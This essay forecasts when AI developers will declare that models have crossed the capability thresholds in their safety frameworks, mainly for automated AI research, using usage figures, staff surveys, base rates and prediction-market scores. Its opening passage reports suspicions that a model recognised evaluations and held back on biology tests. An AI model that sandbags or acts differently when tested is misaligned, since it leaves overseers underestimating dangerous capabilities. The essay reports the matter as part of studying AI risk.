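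Test scores may also understate the model's ability. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and thezvi suspects that it held back on some of the biology tests. OpenAI's framework already addresses this by using a conservative upper estimate of what the model would have scored if it had tried. A developer that did this would declare threshold crossings sooner.

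### The research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 6 September, ten weeks before the declaration, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Such a system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

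The supporting figures come from monitoring how OpenAI's research staff use coding agents. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than people worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day.

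*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 3.1 figure as more than three days of research output per human day. But OpenAI measured running time, and an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful.

The distinction determines whether the September figures already amounted to High. Giving each researcher a full-time human assistant would add one engineer-day for each day a researcher worked. With 3.1 agent-days, OpenAI would get the same benefit if an average agent-day were worth about a third of a good engineer's day (1 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 0.32). At the point in June when agent-days equalled researcher-days, an agent-day would have had to be worth a whole engineer's day. The crossing would therefore date to June if agents were nearly as good as engineers, and to August if they were a third as good.

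OpenAI's other figures suggest that the value of an agent-day is fairly low. Over the six months to July, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Use was also uneven, whereas the definition describes the equivalent of an assistant for *every* researcher. However, attendance fell at the office hours where several teams helped researchers fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding office hours. One would expect this if each researcher had gained a competent assistant.

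OpenAI evidently considered an intern less capable than a mid-career engineer, since it had released GPT-6 Astra three days before the announcement without rating it High. The announcement came 72 days before the crossing and turned out to be a good public sign that one was near, though OpenAI did not present it as a warning about the threshold.

### Anthropic moves from tests to staff opinion

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could still use its checkpoint for software tasks as a simple way to rule out that a model had crossed the AI research thresholds.

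That stopped working within six months. Anthropic determined in November that Claude Opus 4.5 did not cross AI R&D-4, the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but it qualified the finding, as dave-engineer (2025) points out in *claude opus 4.5 system card*. The model had roughly reached the benchmark scores that Anthropic had set in advance as the limit for a straightforward rule-out, so Anthropic also relied on a survey of employees who used its coding tool heavily and on general impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks.

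By February 2026, Anthropic's survey of its employees had become the main evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, so they could no longer help rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and none of them thought so. They said it still struggled to manage week-long tasks with the usual ambiguities and to understand the organisation's priorities. Their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

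The survey is useful because people who work with the model every day know what an entry-level researcher at Anthropic does, and no benchmark covers the whole job. But the sample was small. If one in six of all such employees had believed the model could do the job, a random group of 16 would still have unanimously said no about 5% of the time ((5/6)¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). The respondents also worked for the company that would face the consequences of a yes. For a forecaster, the bigger problem is that these opinions have no published trend to extrapolate, as benchmark scores do when they rise from model to model. Survey results can also go from zero to a majority when people get used to one new feature.

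thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, considered it right to release the model under ASL-3 but argued that Anthropic's process for such judgements was breaking down, and that it was not on track to get the right answer reliably for Opus 5.

In case its judgment was wrong, Anthropic had promised extra reporting on every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, and it kept that promise with its sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6. METR then provided an outside check in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. For this review, Anthropic gave METR a non-public supplement to its February risk report, including an internal review and some results of its monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating research. METR could compare these with its own measurements of Claude models. This kind of evidence bears most directly on the threshold, but forecasters outside the two organisations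 had nothing comparable.

Less than three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the lower threshold and kept only the much higher one. Anthropic had other reasons for the rewrite, and there's no need to suspect that it dropped the threshold to avoid declaring a crossing. As of March, though, it no longer had to judge whether a model had crossed the lower threshold, which had become "increasingly difficult" in February.

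The higher threshold made verdicts easier to reach again. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was about as capable at research as Claude Mythos 5 and "not close to substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers. It also found that the model did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

### What doubling the pace would take

The hardest evidence to interpret came with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. *Section 2* of the notes on Anthropic's policy records a roughly fourfold productivity gain. Anthropic's position was that a fourfold gain for researchers does not translate into a fourfold gain in progress, so the figure alone does not establish a doubling.

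If automated research speeds up algorithms but not the building of data centres, AI has to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the overall pace. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, which makes a ninefold gain together. Doubling the pace fits two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain. Computing power still brings only its threefold gain, so algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

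The increase in researchers' productivity needed to achieve that depends on what limits progress. In a simple model, the pace of algorithmic progress is productivity raised to a power between 0 and 1. The power is 1 if only researchers' work limits progress, and lower if other things, chiefly compute for experiments, limit it too.

| Power | Pace of algorithmic progress with a fourfold productivity gain | Productivity gain needed to triple the pace |
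|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 9 times |
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 39 times |

If the power is 1, a reliable fourfold gain would already have crossed Anthropic's threshold. At 0.5, the gain would have to more than double to cross it, and at 0.3 it would have to grow nearly tenfold. Nobody has established the right value, so even a perfect forecast of researchers' productivity would leave the date uncertain by years. OpenAI is cautious about its own figures for the same reasons, saying that as agents take over the tasks that are easiest to automate, the rest become the bottleneck, and that computing power may limit progress more over time.

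Anthropic also has to show that AI caused any acceleration. According to the notes, it confidently traced the gains behind Mythos Preview to human research, and early claims of large contributions from AI did not hold up when staff investigated them. thezvi suggests that part of the recent steepening in Anthropic's trend may come from greater resources and from catching up with OpenAI, which used to be ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than from automation.

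The notes also describe an obstacle to early detection. How soon a model appeared reflects the help its developers had from earlier models, so if Mythos Preview doubled the speed of research at Anthropic, the evidence would be in the models that came after it.

OpenAI's Critical level has the same delay, because one way to reach it requires several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. OpenAI gives the example of making a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in four weeks. If "several" means three months, OpenAI's models would advance about three generations before the company could say that the condition had been met. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. Its leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent, but deciding whether a model meets that description would again be a matter of judgement.

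### Have the thresholds in effect been met?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude, supervised by people, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

If the share follows an S-shaped curve, its growth from 1% to 26% in six months would bring it to 50% in October 2026 and 90% around the end of January 2027. This forecast is weak because it rests on two data points and because Claude will have taken over the easiest work first. It is mainly useful for showing what the figure leaves out. Even at 90%, the remaining 10% might include every decision about what to study, in which case Anthropic could not replace its staff.

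The strongest argument that a model has crossed a threshold concerns AI R&D-4, the level that Anthropic abolished. A company whose model leads a quarter of its research would find it hard to show that the model could not replace its most junior remote researcher. Under the 2025 policy, failing to show this would have been enough for a precautionary designation. Someone who applied that policy literally could reasonably date the crossing to spring or summer 2026.

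However, leading a project under supervision is not the same as doing a whole job, and tests of Mythos Preview found the same weaknesses that staff had described in Opus 4.6. METR and Epoch AI gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers called it a significant step up in usefulness for real research, but found it poor at judging the quality of ideas and testing hypotheses, and overconfident in its conclusions. The testers had very little time, so these results are a lower bound on what the model can do. The weaknesses probably matter less for an entry-level post, where somebody else chooses the problem, than for running a research programme.

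The evidence still favours the developers' judgement that no model has crossed the higher thresholds. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities, judge the results and decide what to scale up. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company's statement that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Both companies have an interest in saying this, but they also want to impress investors and recruits with how much AI does for them. Even in the figures they published for that purpose, people still direct the research.

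OpenAI's High level lies between these cases. OpenAI has now declared that a model has reached it, and the usage figures make it plausible that this happened earlier, perhaps by three to five months.

### The forecasts

Manifold had a market on when OpenAI would first report a model with High capability in this domain. The table uses the market's prices from December 2025, scored against the declaration of 17 November 2026.

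| Deadline | Price | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 16% | No | 0.03 |
| Mid-2026 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| End of 2026 | 31% | Yes | 0.48 |
| Mid-2027 | 43% | Yes | 0.32 |
| End of 2027 | 46% | Yes | 0.29 |
| Mid-2028 | 59% | Yes | 0.17 |

The rows all depend on one event, so averaging them would wrongly treat them as six separate forecasts. The prices put the median date around the end of February 2028, about 15 months too late. Still, a 31% chance of a crossing by the end of 2026 was not a bad forecast, and traders were right to expect no crossing in the following six months. They did not foresee the crossing in the second half of 2026. Given no crossing by July and no other news, the December prices implied a 14% chance of one in the rest of the year (11 ÷ 80).

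Traders may not have put much thought into these numbers. The price was 16% for a deadline only weeks away, and extending the deadline through the second half of 2027 raised it by only three points, while the next half-year added 13. Both patterns suggest that few traders were following the market closely.

This market remained usable despite the rewording that spoiled many others. OpenAI had said it would revise its framework, so a strict judge would want to confirm that the April 2025 definition still applied in November. But OpenAI made its declaration under the same name and at the same level, so only a substantial change in meaning would justify an answer other than Yes.

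The open forecasts about Anthropic are less useful. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) opened on 2 July 2025 and stays open until 2041. In November 2025, the combined forecast from two people was 14 August 2027 for AI R&D-4 and 22 February 2028 for AI R&D-5. The question was meant to resolve when Anthropic announced that a model had reached either level, but Anthropic no longer uses those labels.

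Level 5 can probably still be used, because it concerned a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling, which is close to Anthropic's present test of a doubled pace. The match is imperfect because Anthropic could also declare the new threshold crossed if it judges that a model can replace its staff, before any acceleration is recorded.

Anthropic's edit to its thresholds has left no clear way to resolve the level 4 question. The question asks when a system has "reached or surpassed" the level, so a judge could count a declaration under the new threshold, since a model that can replace every researcher can surely replace a junior one. But level 4 would then resolve on the same day as level 5, and the 192 days that forecasters put between them would count as an error, even though Anthropic's edit caused it. Voiding the question would be fairer to the forecasters, but it would discard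 one of the few public forecasts of when AI would be able to do a junior researcher's job, at about the time Anthropic's own figures suggest the answer will be known.

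## Base rates from all declared crossings

Anthropic declared a crossing in AI research a week before OpenAI did. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company amended its stock-market prospectus on 10 November 2026 to say it had met its threshold for a doubled pace of AI progress. It based this on the progress it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had written that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. Zinner found no announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a forecaster who watched only those would have missed the crossing. Zinner shares the post's byline with a bot, so the filing itself is a safer source for settling a bet on this.

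With this filing, OpenAI has declared four crossings and Anthropic two. Forecasters can use the dates to calculate a base rate, dividing the number of crossings by the time that companies spent waiting for them, and assume that future crossings will come at the same rate. This method needs no benchmark, trend or panel of experts.

### Fifteen clocks

Each wait in the table starts when the threshold comes into force. For a higher level, it starts when the company declares that the level below has been crossed, or drops that level. The wait ends when the company declares a crossing, or on 4 December 2026 if it hasn't declared one by then. A plus sign marks a wait that ended without a declared crossing.

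| Threshold | Clock starts | Declared crossing | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| Biology and chemistry, High | 15 Apr 2025 | 17 Jul 2025 | 93 | Precautionary |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | 17 Jul 2025 | None | 505+ | |
| Cybersecurity, High | 15 Apr 2025 | 5 Feb 2026 | 296 | Precautionary |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | 5 Feb 2026 | 1 Sep 2026 | 208 | Firm finding |
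| Self-improvement, High | 15 Apr 2025 | 17 Nov 2026 | 581 | Firm finding |
| Self-improvement, Critical | 17 Nov 2026 | None | 17+ | |
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Known weapons (CBRN-3) | 15 Oct 2024 | 22 May 2025 | 219 | Precautionary |
| State programmes, later novel weapons (CBRN-4, then CB-2) | 22 May 2025 | None | 561+ | |
| Entry-level researcher (AI R&D-4) | 15 Oct 2024 | None; dropped 24 Feb 2026 | 497+ | |
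| Doubled pace, or replacing research staff | 24 Feb 2026 | 10 Nov 2026 | 259 | Expected from future models |
| **Google DeepMind** | | | | |
| Biological and related weapons | 22 Sep 2025 | None | 438+ | |
| Cybersecurity | 22 Sep 2025 | None | 438+ | |
| Manipulation | 22 Sep 2025 | None | 438+ | |
| AI research | 22 Sep 2025 | None | 438+ | |
| Misalignment | 22 Sep 2025 | None; merged into AI research 17 Apr 2026 | 207+ | |

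Several entries depend on judgment calls. Anthropic's clocks start with version 2.0 of its policy. That version had a single threshold for AI research, which Anthropic split into two levels on 31 March 2025, according to the update log quoted by AI for Less Suffering. Google DeepMind's clocks start with version 3.0 of its framework, which sharpened the definitions. The count of crossings excludes Google's finding that it could not rule out Gemini 4 Argon "approaching" two thresholds, though someone else might include it.

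A second model at a level the company has already declared does not count as a new crossing either. On 5 November, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported a Critical rating for a model that finds and exploits security flaws. OpenAI had already reached that level in September, so anyone counting headlines would have wrongly added a crossing that day.

METR compared twelve frameworks, nine of which have capability thresholds, so the table is missing six developers with thresholds, including Meta and xAI. It is unclear whether any of the six has declared a crossing. Crossings of Meta's thresholds would be hard to date because the thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. A Meta model might not qualify if a rival has already released an equally dangerous one.

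### OpenAI's rate

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has three domains, and each has one clock running at a time until OpenAI declares Critical. The clocks add up to 1,700 threshold-days, or 4.65 years of waiting, with four crossings:

rate = 4 ÷ 4.65 ≈ 0.86 crossings per year of waiting

If the rate is constant, the chance that OpenAI declares a given next threshold crossed within a year is 1 − e^(−0.86), or about 58%.

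Four crossings are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the true rate produced an average of only 1.09 crossings in 1,700 days (4.65 years), OpenAI would still have had about a 2.5% chance of declaring four or more. If it produced an average of 10.24, OpenAI would have had about a 2.5% chance of declaring four or fewer. Dividing both averages by 4.65 gives a 95% range of 0.23 to 2.20 crossings a year, which puts the chance of at least one crossing within twelve months between 21% and 89%.

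The estimate depends heavily on one announcement. If OpenAI had not declared GPT-6.2 Astra to be High for self-improvement in November, there would be three crossings in the same 1,700 days, which gives a rate of 0.64 a year and a 47% chance of a crossing within twelve months (range 12% to 85%).

### Why the uncrossed thresholds belong in the count

OpenAI's four completed waits average 295 days. This understates the typical wait because it leaves out thresholds that OpenAI has not yet crossed, and longer waits are more likely to be unfinished. The biological Critical threshold, for example, has already gone 505 days without a crossing. Dividing all 1,700 days, including those from unfinished waits, by the four crossings gives 425 days per crossing.

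The distortion is much larger when all three companies are included. The six completed waits average 276 days, which implies a 73% chance of a crossing within a year. Counting every day of waiting gives 866 days per crossing and a 34% chance.

| Developer | Crossings | Threshold-days | Rate per year | Chance within 12 months | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 1,700 | 0.86 | 58% | 21% to 89% |
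| Anthropic | 2 | 1,536 | 0.48 | 38% | 6% to 82% |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 1,959 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 50% |
| All three | 6 | 5,195 | 0.42 | 34% | 14% to 60% |

If all three companies shared the combined rate, Google would have about a one in ten chance of going this long without a declaration. That is unusual but not enough to show that Google is slower to declare, and its row is not a forecast that it will never declare anything. The combined chance rises from 34% to 44% if Argon counts as crossing two thresholds in mid-October, which depends on how the disputed word "approaching" is read. Starting Google's clocks with its first framework in May 2024 would lower the combined chance, because it would add 493 days for each threshold that existed then.

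These percentages are for one threshold. Seven clocks were still running on 4 December: two at OpenAI, one at Anthropic and four at Google. At the combined rate, we would expect about three crossings among them in a year. If crossings were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 95%.

### Crossings that come together

Crossings are not independent, partly because a single model can reach several thresholds. The six crossings in the table all have different dates, but that is partly because companies declare early in some domains as a precaution. If only firm findings counted for OpenAI, High in biology would still be uncrossed, and one model would have crossed both High and Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. That would make three crossings in the same 1,700 days, which is again 0.64 a year, but on only two separate occasions. Argon could also cross two thresholds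 at once at Google, since the same finding covers hacking and biology.

Companies also seem to declare crossings close together. OpenAI's declaration came 56 days after Anthropic's in biology and seven days after in AI research. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that multiple companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Anthropic had hoped for something like this. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it planned to use its evidence from an important crossing to press other companies and governments to act.

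The companies may have had equally capable models at about the same time, without influencing one another. Which explanation is right hardly matters for the forecast. If each of the two pairs counts as one episode, there are four independent episodes instead of six, and the range for the combined chance widens from 14–60% to roughly 11–66%.

Influence could also discourage declarations, or at least make them matter less. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the risks have changed and saying so publicly. OpenAI would then still declare a crossing, but the declaration would have weaker consequences.

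### Release days

The formula treats a crossing as equally likely on any day, but OpenAI publishes its findings with each frontier release, and all four of its crossings came on the day of a release or two days before one. For a question about the next three weeks, whether OpenAI has a major model ready matters far more than the base rate. Over a year, with many releases, the formula's assumption causes less error.

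A slower release schedule would also lower the rate of declared crossings without any change in what the models can do. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the start of pretraining for its next one from November to at least January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The rates in the table come from a period of rapid releases, so they are probably somewhat high for the first months of 2027, at least for misuse thresholds.

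Anthropic's latest declaration shows that a developer can declare a crossing without releasing a model. The company was about to sell shares, and prospectuses have to warn investors about risks. Its first filing, on 26 October, declared no crossing. An amended filing said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and the next amendment said that it had. Nothing in the history of AI safety frameworks would have led a forecaster to expect a share sale to determine when a crossing was declared.

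### Is the rate constant?

AI progress has sped up, so assuming a constant rate is questionable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If a threshold describes a fixed level of ability and scores climb twice as fast, the remaining time until a model crosses it should be about half as long.

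The declarations show only a hint of acceleration. Before October 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic declared two crossings in 1,209 threshold-days, or 0.60 per threshold-year. Since then they have declared four in 2,027, or 0.72 per threshold-year. With so few events, the data are consistent with the rate doubling, staying the same or falling. Declarations are also a poor measure of acceleration because Anthropic moved from declaring whenever it was in doubt to a more demanding standard during the same period.

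The date of a declaration does not show when progress reached the threshold. On 22 September, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI, but it declared the crossing 49 days later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that, by METR's calculation, figures in the unredacted report imply an acceleration of 1.97 times, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

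*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already. If the correct date is 15 July, the wait was 141 days instead of 259. Six declarations can't support a base rate for capabilities, because for most of them nobody knows to within several months when the capability arrived.

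### First and second levels

Higher levels should take longer to reach, and at OpenAI they have. OpenAI crossed three High thresholds in 970 threshold-days (1.13 per threshold-year) and one Critical threshold in 730 threshold-days (0.50 per threshold-year). At these rates, the chance of crossing a given threshold within twelve months is 68% for High and 39% for Critical.

This difference could easily be luck. If both levels had the same rate, four crossings would split at least this heavily towards High about 43% of the time. Including Anthropic gives four first-level crossings in 1,686 days and two second-level crossings in 1,550 days, which imply twelve-month chances of 58% and 38%. That split would also be common if both levels had the same rate.

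Adding Google reverses the order, because its clocks are all for first levels and none has ended in a crossing. The first-level rate for the three companies falls to 0.40 a year, below the second-level rate of 0.47. A second-level clock usually starts only once a company has declared the first level, so all the second-level waits come from companies that declare readily or have more capable models. The reversal therefore doesn't mean that the second level is easier to reach. Comparing levels within one company avoids this selection effect but leaves hardly any data.

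The wording of the thresholds is a better reason than the counts to expect longer waits at the higher level. In biology, for example, High is about helping novices with known threats, while Critical is mainly about novel threats. So 0.50 a year is a more sensible starting rate than 0.86 for each of OpenAI's two remaining clocks. At that rate, OpenAI has about a 63% chance of declaring at least one of the two crossings within a year.

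It is harder to judge when Anthropic will cross CB-2. In September, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of that threshold. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the November model did not cross it either, but asks what score would have triggered it. The post describes an exercise in which graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a stated trigger, forecasters can't tell from this improvement how much time is left before a crossing.

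### When a company rewrites the threshold

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated research and novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. Each update arguably created a new threshold and restarted the count of time until it is crossed.

Restarting the clock when a threshold changes doesn't distort the estimated rate, as long as the days before the change stay in the count. If the rate is constant, 561 days without a crossing are the same evidence whether they belong to one threshold or are split between two. Dropping the earlier days inflates the rate. For example, Anthropic last changed its AI research threshold in July 2026. Counting only from mid-July shortens the wait until the declaration from 259 days to about 118, which raises the apparent rate for that threshold from 1.4 to 3.1 a year.

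OpenAI's rate has this problem too, because its waiting times are measured from the April 2025 rewrite of its framework. OpenAI declared a model High in biology only 93 days after the rewrite, but it had had a very similar threshold since December 2023, about 19 months before the declaration. Less than two months before the rewrite, OpenAI had also written that its models were on the cusp of High, so a short wait was to be expected.

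OpenAI declared no model High under the 2023 framework. Adding about 16 months for each of the three domains that carried over gives four crossings in 8.65 years, or 0.46 a year, and a twelve-month chance of 37%. One argument against adding all of this time is that the models of early 2024 were much further from these thresholds, so they are weak evidence about a developer whose models are now close. For OpenAI as a whole, a range of 37% to 58% reflects this choice better than either number alone. The framework rewrite that OpenAI promised in August 2026 could also restart the two observation periods still running.

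A rewrite can also remove a crossing that was about to happen. Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher threshold after 497 days, when it was finding the level increasingly difficult to rule out. The usual method for handling unfinished waits assumes that the reason a wait ended early is unrelated to how near the crossing was, but this threshold was plainly close when Anthropic dropped it. If Anthropic had declared a crossing that day instead, its count of crossings would be three rather than two, and its twelve-month chance of a crossing would be 51% rather than 38%.

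### What the base rate said in February 2026

OpenAI's Critical designation in cybersecurity offers a test with dates that nobody could have chosen to fit the result. On 5 February 2026, the day OpenAI declared High, its framework had produced two crossings in 888 threshold-days:

| Threshold | Days by 5 February 2026 | Crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | 93 | Yes |
| Cybersecurity, High | 296 | Yes |
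| Self-improvement, High | 296 | No |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | 203 | No |
| **Total** | **888** | **2** |

That is 0.82 crossings a year. A forecaster using this rate would have given a 37% chance of crossing the Critical threshold in cybersecurity by 1 September 2026, the actual date of the crossing, and a 52% chance by the end of the year. The median forecast date would have been 10 December, 100 days too late. On a question with an end-of-year deadline, the 52% forecast would have received a Brier score of 0.23, slightly better than the 0.25 for a coin toss. Because the rate is based on only two events, the 95% range around the 37% is about 6% to 82%.

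The lone Metaculus forecaster was 234 days too late about Critical, though that forecast was already public in November 2025, before OpenAI had declared High. On 16 November the framework had produced one crossing in 645 threshold-days. A base-rate forecast made then would have put High in February 2027, a year too late, and Critical in November 2028. The forecaster had the same number of past crossings to work from and did far better, missing High by 74 days.

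Using all three companies' records in February would have produced a less accurate forecast than using OpenAI's alone, because most of the extra threshold-days came from companies that declare crossings less often. By then the companies had declared three crossings in 2,524 threshold-days, which gives a 22% chance of Critical by 1 September and a median date in September 2027. A forecaster in February would have had only a few months of Google's record as grounds for excluding it.
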